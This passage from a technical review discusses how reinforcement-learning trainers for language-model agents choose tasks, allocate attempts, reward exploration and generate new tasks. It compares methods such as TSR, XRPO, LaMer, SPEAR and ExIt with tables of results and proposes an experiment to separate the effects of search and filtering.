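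The estimate for an unused bin grows less certain over time, so the trainer eventually tries that bin again. This is exploration in the bandit sense, which the instance filter lacks. The method removed 55% to 96% of unanimous groups without discarding any answers during training. But sorting the pool took about 304,000 answers, more than nine times as many as the largest training run in the main comparison, though the sorted pool can be reused for many runs.

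This kind of prediction could let agents train on a much wider variety of tasks in each update. TSR searches on 16 tasks to train on four. If the trainer could predict which tasks will be informative, it could search only on those and get 16 useful tasks from the same search effort.

The prediction would have to account for the search, though. Suppose the trainer picks tasks that the agent solves half the time, because their returns vary most without search, and then keeps the best 16 of 32 attempts. More than half of the groups would contain only successes, giving GRPO no learning signal. With this best-of-N search, the trainer should pick tasks that the agent solves about 25% of the time. TSR avoids this mistake by measuring spread after the search, but it wastes the searches on tasks that are then filtered out. A predictor could also avoid it by updating its estimates from the returns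 that remain after the search.

### What the experiments leave out

Every TSR agent trained with both search and the filter, while the baseline used only the filter. The results therefore measure what search adds to filtering, but not how well search works alone or whether the filter still helps once search has improved the attempts. On FrozenLake, the combination reached 60.7% and filtering alone reached about 50%. If search alone also reached 60.7%, the filter would be unnecessary there. If it reached only about 50%, the two mechanisms would depend on each other.

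Djuhera and colleagues also never used extra compute for more tasks, since their larger baselines only made more attempts at the same 16. The paper doesn't specify how the trainer chose which 16 attempts per task to train on. If the choice was random, the extra attempts could not have helped, because a random 16 out of 64 attempts are no better on average than 16 fresh ones. Xu and colleagues, discussing the limits of their own method, note that more prompts with fewer attempts each might bring similar gains where training needs a greater variety of prompts. The closest precedent for agents is Wang and colleagues' experiment on dividing a fixed batch between tasks and attempts, but it used no search.

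One practical reason to try more tasks is that beam search did nearly as well with two candidates per turn as with four, so the compute for the extra candidates could have been used to try twice as many tasks.

The TSR experiments do not measure task coverage. Djuhera and colleagues report success, reward, entropy, response length, turns and gradient norms, but these metrics do not show which tasks passed the filter, how hard they were, or whether the same kinds of task kept recurring.

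### An experiment that would separate the effects

The natural design is to train agents with search, filtering, both, or neither, then add arms that spend extra compute on tasks. The table shows this design for GRPO on FrozenLake, where M is the number of candidates per turn and the beam width is always two. Three of the seven results already exist.

| Arm | Tasks sampled | Attempts | Tasks in the update | Success (%) |
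|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | plain | 16 | – |
| Filter only | 16 | plain | 4 | 48.7 |
| Search only | 16 | beam, M = 2 | 16 | – |
| Both | 16 | beam, M = 2 | 4 | 59.5 |
| More search | 16 | beam, M = 4 | 4 | 60.7 |
| More tasks | 32 | plain | 8 | – |
| Search and more tasks | 32 | beam, M = 2 | 8 | – |

The first four arms execute about the same number of actions per step, and the last three execute twice as many. From the first four, one can calculate the interaction:

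$$(\text{both}-\text{search only})-(\text{filter only}-\text{neither})$$

A positive interaction would mean that the filter helps more when the trainer also searches, and a negative one would mean that the benefits of the two mechanisms partly overlap. Detecting a small interaction takes many runs because the errors of all four arms add up. If results vary by about 1.5 points between runs, as they did in TSR, three runs per arm give a standard error of 1.7 points, so only an interaction of about 3.5 points or more would be distinguishable from noise. Ten runs per arm would lower that threshold to about 1.9 points.

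The arms should also update the model equally often and on comparable amounts of data. An unfiltered step supplies 256 attempts and a filtered one 64. With the usual 32 attempts per update, the unfiltered agent would get eight updates per step and the filtered agent two, but updating the unfiltered agent on 128 attempts at a time would give it two as well. A control that keeps four tasks at random would show whether the ranking has an effect beyond that of the smaller batch. In the two arms with 32 tasks, the trainer could calculate advantages from all 16 attempts per task but train on only eight, taking one from each tree when it uses beam search. The update would then contain 64 attempts from twice as many tasks.

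Each arm needs its own learning rate, because otherwise an apparent benefit from more tasks could come from a better-suited rate. TSR used a single rate throughout. Cheng and colleagues found that raising the rate with the square root of the batch size worked best, so a batch four times as large would start from twice the rate. Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. In one of Koyluoglu's configurations, doubling the learning rate lowered accuracy with random problems from 41.0% to 36.9%. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* treats the number of prompts and the number of attempts as two dimensions of one batch, and argues that changing either can leave learning per sample roughly the same after retuning.

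It is also necessary to test more than one split between tasks and attempts, because a comparison at a single setting in Koyluoglu's experiments could have favoured either random selection or the predictive method. With 128 answers per step, random selection did best with four problems and 32 answers each, while the predictive method did best with 32 problems and four answers each. The predictive method led by 2.1 points in the 32-problem configuration, but trailed by 0.3 with four problems and 16 answers each.

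The simplest record of coverage is a list of the tasks used in each update. From this, the trainer could count the distinct tasks used over the run and, in WebShop, the kinds of product they covered. Koyluoglu measured variety of difficulty as the entropy of the difficulty bins used in one step. Four tasks from one bin give 0 bits, two from each of two bins give 1 bit, and four from different bins give 2 bits. Across ten configurations, the benefit of selecting problems correlated strongly with this entropy (r = 0.88) but not at all with the share of unanimous groups removed. However, when Koyluoglu raised the entropy directly, accuracy improved much less than the correlation predicted. Variety of difficulty may therefore be more a sign of a good configuration than the cause of the gain.

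The tests should include tasks unlike those in training, where extra variety is most likely to help. Wang and colleagues used larger Sokoban boards, but their best agent solved only 6.6% of them, so the comparison would need a stronger agent or slightly smaller boards. Repeating each test task 16 times would also show whether an arm lets the agent solve additional tasks or makes it more reliable on those it could already solve.

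The most informative comparison would be among the three arms with the larger budget. If the arm with more tasks and plain attempts stayed near 50% on FrozenLake, better attempts would matter more than task variety there. If search on 32 tasks clearly beat the wider search on 16, task variety would add a benefit beyond that of better attempts.

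## Other ways to pursue both aims

TSR searches for better attempts at each task and then drops whole tasks. Other methods change how many attempts each task gets, which behaviour earns a reward, how training conditions shift over time, or which tasks exist. Most make the attempts at a task more varied or more useful, but few widen the range of tasks that contribute to an update.

### More attempts where the outcome is uncertain

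GRPO normally makes the same number of attempts at every task. *XRPO* (Bamba, Fang and colleagues, 2025) divides the attempts unequally among tasks. They tested this on single-turn mathematics and programming problems, not on agents.

With 16 problems and 128 rollouts per step, the model first makes four attempts at each problem. The trainer then hands out the remaining 64 over two rounds, in proportion to a priority score:

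$$\Pi_q=s_q\left(\frac{t_{n-1}}{\sqrt n}-\frac{t_n}{\sqrt{n+1}}\right)+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1+T)}{n}}$$

Here n is the number of attempts so far at problem q, s is the standard deviation of their rewards, T is the number of rollouts allocated in the round, and λ is a constant. The t values come from Student's t-distribution and convert a standard error into a confidence interval. The first term estimates how much one more attempt would narrow the interval around the problem's average reward. The second term favours problems with few attempts, as the bonus in the upper-confidence-bound rule does.

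After four attempts, at 95% confidence, the bracket equals 0.35. A problem with two successes has a standard deviation of 0.58, so its first term is 0.20. The first term is 0.17 with one success and zero with none or four. If λ is 0.1, the second term adds about 0.1 to every problem, so a problem with two successes gets about three times as many extra attempts as an unsolved one. In training, problems received between zero and seven extra attempts. The count n resets at each step, so the second term doesn't favor problems that have received few attempts over the whole run.

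When every attempt at a problem has failed, XRPO also adds to the prompt, as worked examples, the solutions to up to two similar problems that the model solved earlier in training. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, these examples raised accuracy on training problems from 37.7% to 41.5%, while randomly chosen examples raised it only to 38.1%.

These examples are the part of XRPO that can add problems to an update. During training, they turned failure into success on about 4% of hard problems for the same model. If five problems in a batch have no success after the first round, that adds roughly one problem to the update every five steps. The gain is small, but a filter based on return spread would never keep these problems.

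XRPO also gives more weight to unusual successes. For each correct answer y, the trainer compares the average log-probability per token, s(y), with the group's average and adjusts the advantage:

$$A^+=A+\min\big\{\max\{2.5\,(1-e^{\,s(y)-\bar s}),\,0\},\;0.5A\big\}$$

Suppose two correct answers each have an advantage of 1 and the group's average is −0.30. An answer at −0.35 ends up with an advantage of 1.12, while a more surprising one at −0.60 reaches the bonus's cap, which is half the original advantage, and ends up with 1.5. This helps keep one of two equally good methods from taking over by chance. The bonus can't help groups whose advantages have vanished, though Bamba and colleagues say it does, because the cap is zero when the advantage is zero.

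They removed the components in turn and tested the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 120 problems from four competitions.

| Version | One attempt (%) | Majority vote of 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full XRPO | 37.8 | 47.5 |
| Equal attempts per problem | 35.1 | 45.8 |
| No worked examples | 36.9 | 43.3 |
| No bonus for unusual successes | 34.4 | 45.0 |
| Unequal attempts only | 34.3 | 41.7 |
| DAPO | 33.3 | 35.8 |

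The bonus for unusual successes mattered most for single attempts, and it acts only within a problem. The evidence for the allocation rule is weaker. Bamba and colleagues cite XRPO's lead over CurES, a method that allocates attempts by difficulty, as support for allocating by uncertainty. On three of the competitions, XRPO averaged 35.1% and CurES 32.0%. But with unequal attempts alone, XRPO averaged 32.2%, so the rule by itself explains almost none of the lead. It may work better in combination, since returning to equal attempts lowered the full method's score by 2.7 points.

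The two-stage design is another way to choose tasks for an agent before searching, since a few plain attempts would show which tasks the agent already solves every time.

### Rewarding the agent for looking around

An agent can also practise exploration as a separate skill. *Look Before You Leap* found that ordinary training makes agents discover less when they have no task. To counter this, it tests training on batches that mix two kinds of rollout. In a task rollout, the agent pursues a goal and earns 1 for success. In an exploration rollout, it has no goal, and its reward is the share of listed checkpoints it discovers. For example, if the checkpoints are 40 rooms, objects and possible actions, an agent that finds 12 of them earns 0.3.

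GRPO updates the same model on both task rollouts and exploration rollouts. The usual ratio is five to one, so a step with 128 rollouts has about 107 task rollouts and 21 exploration rollouts.

The next table shows how the ratio affected a 4-billion-parameter model's performance on household chores in ALFWorld. In the last column, the agent explores before it receives its task, writes a summary of what it found, and uses the summary while it works.

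| Task to exploration rollouts | Straight to the task (%) | Exploring first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 49.7 | 54.4 |
| 1:10 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| 1:5 | 79.5 | 73.2 |
| 1:3 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| 3:1 | 86.1 | 88.1 |
| 5:1 | 90.5 | 92.7 |
| 10:1 | 87.9 | 91.0 |
| Tasks only | 84.6 | 84.3 |

Replacing a sixth of the task rollouts with exploration raised success by 5.9 points, several times the variation between results. This may slightly overstate the gain, because the 5:1 ratio of task to exploration rollouts was the best of eight settings on this environment. With the same ratio, success rose by 3.7 points on the crafting game TextCraft and only 0.3 on the science simulator ScienceWorld. A 7-billion-parameter model gained between 1.9 and 3.3 points on the three environments.

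Training the 4B model on exploration alone, with no task reward, also raised its completion rate from 30.9% to 49.7% on the chores and from 34.1% to 70.3% on TextCraft. The agent presumably learns which commands work and what they do. One agent trained only on tasks repeated a command to cool a mug with a fridge, though it wasn't at the fridge, until its hundred steps ran out. The mixed training cut the share of repeated actions in failed episodes from 63.4% to 24.9%.

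Exploring first helps only an agent that explores well. It made little difference to the agent trained only on tasks. In a separate test, notes from just ten steps of exploration lowered another model's success rate.

The method shows the agent more of each environment but adds no new goals. The agent can still learn about a household where every task attempt fails, because an exploration rollout that finds 15 checkpoints earns a different reward from one that finds 12. These rewards don't teach it how to do the chore. After exploration training, performance also fell less when the researchers moved objects, changed the conditions for using them or added distracting lookalikes. An agent that can investigate a changed environment may therefore need less variety in its training tasks.

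The checkpoint list limits where trainers can use this reward. A program extracts the list from the simulator's internal state, such as the recipe graph in TextCraft. A live website has no equivalent, so someone would have to write the list or find another measure of discovery.

### Letting one attempt inform the next

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, reward an early attempt for its contribution to later ones. Their method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three episodes at a task, all from the same starting state. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong. It can read this reflection and the record of its earlier actions in the next episode. An action at turn t of episode n receives the credit

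$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m>n}\gamma^{\,m-n}g_0^{(m)}$$

where the first term is the return from that action to the end of its own episode and each later term is the whole return of a later episode. The discount γ is normally 0.6. Suppose the agent fails twice with a return of 0 and then succeeds with a return of 1. Actions in the second episode get 0.6 and those in the first get 0.36, although neither episode earned anything itself. In MineSweeper, where the agent must clear a board without clicking on hidden mines, a losing click can then be worthwhile if it reveals something the agent uses next time.

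Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to adapt to new tasks. The model's parameters stay fixed at deployment, and the agent adapts through the text in its context.

For each task, LaMer runs eight trials of up to three episodes, and the ordinary baseline makes 24 independent attempts. The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest baseline, using a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Success rate (%) | GiGPO, first attempt | GiGPO, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
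|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On WebShop, two further attempts add 21.3 points for LaMer and only 1.8 for GiGPO. But LaMer's first attempt is worse than GiGPO's on both WebShop and MineSweeper, where the agent cannot see everything at the start. This is the classical trade-off between exploration and exploitation. If a customer lets the agent buy only once, GiGPO is the better choice in this comparison. LaMer's advantage depends on being able to start again, which a live shop may not allow after a purchase. LaMer also took about twice as long to train, because the episodes in a trial have to run one after another.

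Jiang and colleagues measured within-task diversity by grouping rollouts with identical states and actions and computing the entropy of the groups. If four rollouts follow the routes A, A, B and C, the entropy is 1.5 bits. Agents trained with LaMer kept more diversity than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, though less than the untrained model.

Like the exploration reward, LaMer makes the agent better at adapting to new tasks without making the training tasks more varied. It runs its extra episodes from the same starting state, so it doesn't add tasks to an update. After training on four kinds of ALFWorld chore, agents tried two others. On chores that involve cooling an object, they succeeded 81.0% of the time with LaMer and 58.1% with ordinary training. On chores that involve moving two objects, the rates were 50.2% and 36.0%.

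### Two schedules in opposite directions

Some methods change the balance between exploration and exploitation during training. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (Qin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) moves from exploration towards exploitation, while *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) moves in the opposite direction. Both orders can work because the two papers use the terms for different things.

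In SPEAR, the method from Qin and colleagues, exploration means trying out tools. The agent earns a small reward for calling them, and the trainer reduces this reward over time. Exploitation means imitating the agent's own past successes, and the weight on this grows:

$$R=R_{\text{outcome}}+\mu R_{\text{tool}}+R_{\text{format}},\qquad \mathcal J=\mathcal J_{\text{GRPO}}+w\,\mathcal J_{\text{imitation}}$$

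Here μ decreases and w increases during training. Experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model and a Python interpreter suggest why the order matters. Without a reward for tool use, the model ran into errors in its own code and soon stopped writing any. With a constant reward, it called the interpreter so often that it ran out of room before giving an answer. When imitation began at the start of training, the model overfitted its few early successes and its entropy collapsed.

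For the imitation term, the trainer stores earlier rollouts that had a positive advantage. Their advantages become outdated as the agent improves, so the trainer recalculates each one as the rollout's return minus the median of recent group averages. Suppose a WebShop rollout had a return of 0.5 when its group averaged 0.2. Once the median group average reaches 0.7, the rollout's new advantage is −0.2, and the trainer ignores it. A perfect purchase with a return of 1 would still have an advantage of 0.3.

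The next table shows results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 |
| With imitation | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| With imitation and tool reward | 88.9 | 77.5 |

Imitation provided most of the gain on WebShop, and the tool reward provided most of it on ALFWorld. The gains were much smaller over a stronger baseline. For a 7B model trained with an improved version of GRPO, SPEAR raised success from 92.4% to 93.8% on ALFWorld and from 80.5% to 84.8% on WebShop. Adding the tool reward can also lower success. With GiGPO, the same model reached 87.5% on WebShop with imitation alone and 83.8% with both imitation and the tool reward.

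Replaying old successes can make an update cover more tasks, because the stored rollouts may come from tasks outside the current batch. It also gives the agent more training on tasks it might otherwise forget. But the store contains only tasks the agent has already done well on, so replay can't extend training to new ones. Qin and colleagues compare success rates, not the number of tasks in the store, so the size of this effect is unknown.

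Xi and colleagues' method, ScalingInter-RL, starts training with a low limit on the number of turns per episode and raises it in stages. When they trained agents to answer questions with a search engine, a fixed limit of ten turns gave better results early on, but training then collapsed. With a fixed limit of five, training was stable but performance levelled off. They call the short episodes exploitation because the agent has to make good use of what it can already do, and the long ones exploration because it has room to try other approaches.

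| Success rate of the 7B model (%) | Test tasks | Without schedule | With schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 50 | 22.0 | 26.0 |
| Deep search | 400 | 34.0 | 38.3 |
| TextCraft | 100 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 90 | 92.2 | 96.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 200 | 50.5 | 57.0 |

The schedule did better in all five environments, but no single difference reaches two standard errors, and the gain on WebArena was only two tasks. Over all 840 test tasks, the agents trained with the schedule solved 458 and those trained without it solved 420. That difference of 4.5 points is just under two standard errors if we treat the tests as independent, so the schedule probably helps.

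A turn limit also affects which tasks contribute to an update. A task that needs eight turns contributes nothing while the limit is five, but it can contribute once the limit reaches eight. If the pool contains long tasks, the schedule therefore narrows the range of useful tasks at first and widens it later. Xi and colleagues don't report how many tasks contribute at each stage.

### Making new tasks from old attempts

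In their survey, Yang and colleagues class curriculum learning, in which the trainer adapts the tasks to the learner, as a form of exploration. A curriculum can reorder existing tasks or create new ones. Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025), in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, create new ones from the agent's own attempts. Their method, Exploratory Iteration (ExIt), works as follows:

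1. The trainer draws either an original task or a saved partial attempt.
2. If it draws a partial attempt, the agent tries to improve the last answer in it and then continues to the end.
3. The trainer scores a group of these rollouts and updates the policy with GRPO.
4. It saves the new attempts, cut off at every turn, as possible starting points for later steps.

The reward for improving an answer is the increase in quality divided by the largest possible increase. If the maximum quality is 1, raising the quality from 0.6 to 0.8 gives a reward of 0.5. The reward is zero if the answer gets worse.

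ExIt keeps a limited number of starting points, those with the highest variance in returns, and samples the higher-variance ones more often. The instance filter uses the same variance to decide what to keep, and ExIt also uses it to choose where the agent starts next. A new starting point has no returns yet, so it inherits the variance of the task it came from.

Suppose a task has five turns, the agent gets each one right 40% of the time, and only a fully correct attempt earns a reward. The agent succeeds in about 1% of attempts, so a group of 16 contains a success only 15% of the time. If the agent starts from a saved attempt with the first three turns correct, it needs only two more. Its success rate is then 16%, and a group of 16 contains a success 94% of the time. The agent can therefore learn the last two turns of a task that a filter could only have dropped from most batches.

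ExIt doesn't guarantee this. If every attempt at the original task fails with the same return, the saved attempts inherit a variance of zero, and the trainer keeps them only while it has space. Tasks that reward partial progress are less affected.

Jiang and colleagues tested ExIt on competition mathematics, conversations that require software tools, and Kaggle machine-learning competitions. The table shows results on unseen tasks as components are added one at a time. Each result is measured after the model has had several chances to improve its answers.

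| Training method | Mathematics (%) | Tool use (%) | Machine learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 18.7 ± 0.4 | 73.5 ± 1.5 | 48.0 ± 0.7 |
| With selection by variance | 18.8 ± 0.7 | 75.4 ± 1.2 | 53.0 ± 9.7 |
| With improvement tasks | 19.6 ± 0.7 | 75.5 ± 1.2 | 47.8 ± 2.5 |
| With requests for a different approach | 20.1 ± 0.7 | 76.8 ± 2.2 | 57.3 ± 7.3 |
| With a diversity bonus (full ExIt) | 20.4 ± 0.5 | 76.4 ± 1.0 | 58.6 ± 2.5 |

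Selection alone did not improve results in mathematics. The full method added 1.7 points in mathematics and 2.9 in tool use. These gains are small but larger than the variation between the three runs. The 10.6-point gain in machine learning is harder to generalise because the agent trained on only three competitions.

The number of distinct training tasks matters more here. Selecting tasks by variance sharply reduced this number because the trainer kept returning to the same high-variance tasks. In tool use, the improvement tasks made up for much of the loss. In machine learning, where GRPO always starts from the same empty script, they added many different starting programs. TSR's filter should repeat tasks less because it draws fresh ones at every step. Even so, the result contradicts the idea that ranking tasks by the spread of their returns is enough to promote variety.

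ExIt adds starting points but not subjects, so training on a thousand half-finished programs from three competitions still covers only those three. One experiment suggests that a variety of subjects also matters, though it is a single case. A 7B model failed to learn a competition called Random Acts of Pizza when trained on it alone, but learned it when two other competitions were added to the training.

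### Invalid and repetitive tasks

ExIt keeps the original problem and its scoring program, so a new task is as valid as its source. Rules can also produce valid tasks. *Look Before You Leap* built one of its altered ALFWorld tests by moving the target objects to other furniture or rooms and ensuring that each chore remained possible. The researchers used these households only for testing, but a trainer could generate training tasks in the same way, with new layouts but the same goals.

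Adding new goals would widen coverage further. *Look Before You Leap* lists three systems, CuES, Learn-by-Interact and Explorer, that try to cover an environment by greatly expanding the set of training tasks. But each new goal needs a correct scoring method, which selection by return spread can't supply.

If a generated Sokoban layout starts with the box in a corner away from the target, every attempt fails, the spread of the returns is close to zero, and the filter drops the task. This wastes 16 attempts but doesn't harm the update. A mathematics problem with a wrong answer key is worse. If the model gives the true answer 70% of the time and the key's wrong answer 20% of the time, the returns have a spread of 0.4, so the filter ranks the problem highly and the update teaches the model the wrong answer. A trainer therefore has to check generated tasks before ranking them, for example by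 running a solver on each Sokoban layout or an independent solution through each scoring program.

Checking that tasks are valid doesn't prevent repetition, since copies of a valid task are also valid. In ExIt, a conversation with ten turns can supply ten starting points that all inherit the same score, so a few productive tasks could fill the store. ExIt counters this by sometimes asking the agent for a substantially different solution. It also multiplies each solution's advantage by the distance between its embedding and the group's average, which strengthens both the reward for unusual successes and the penalty for unusual failures. In the machine-learning tasks, the average cosine distance between starting points was 0.13 with the full method and 0.10 with improvement tasks alone.

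Both measures make solutions more different from one another, but neither limits how many starting points can come from one task. A trainer could set that limit directly by keeping only the few highest-variance starting points from each original task.
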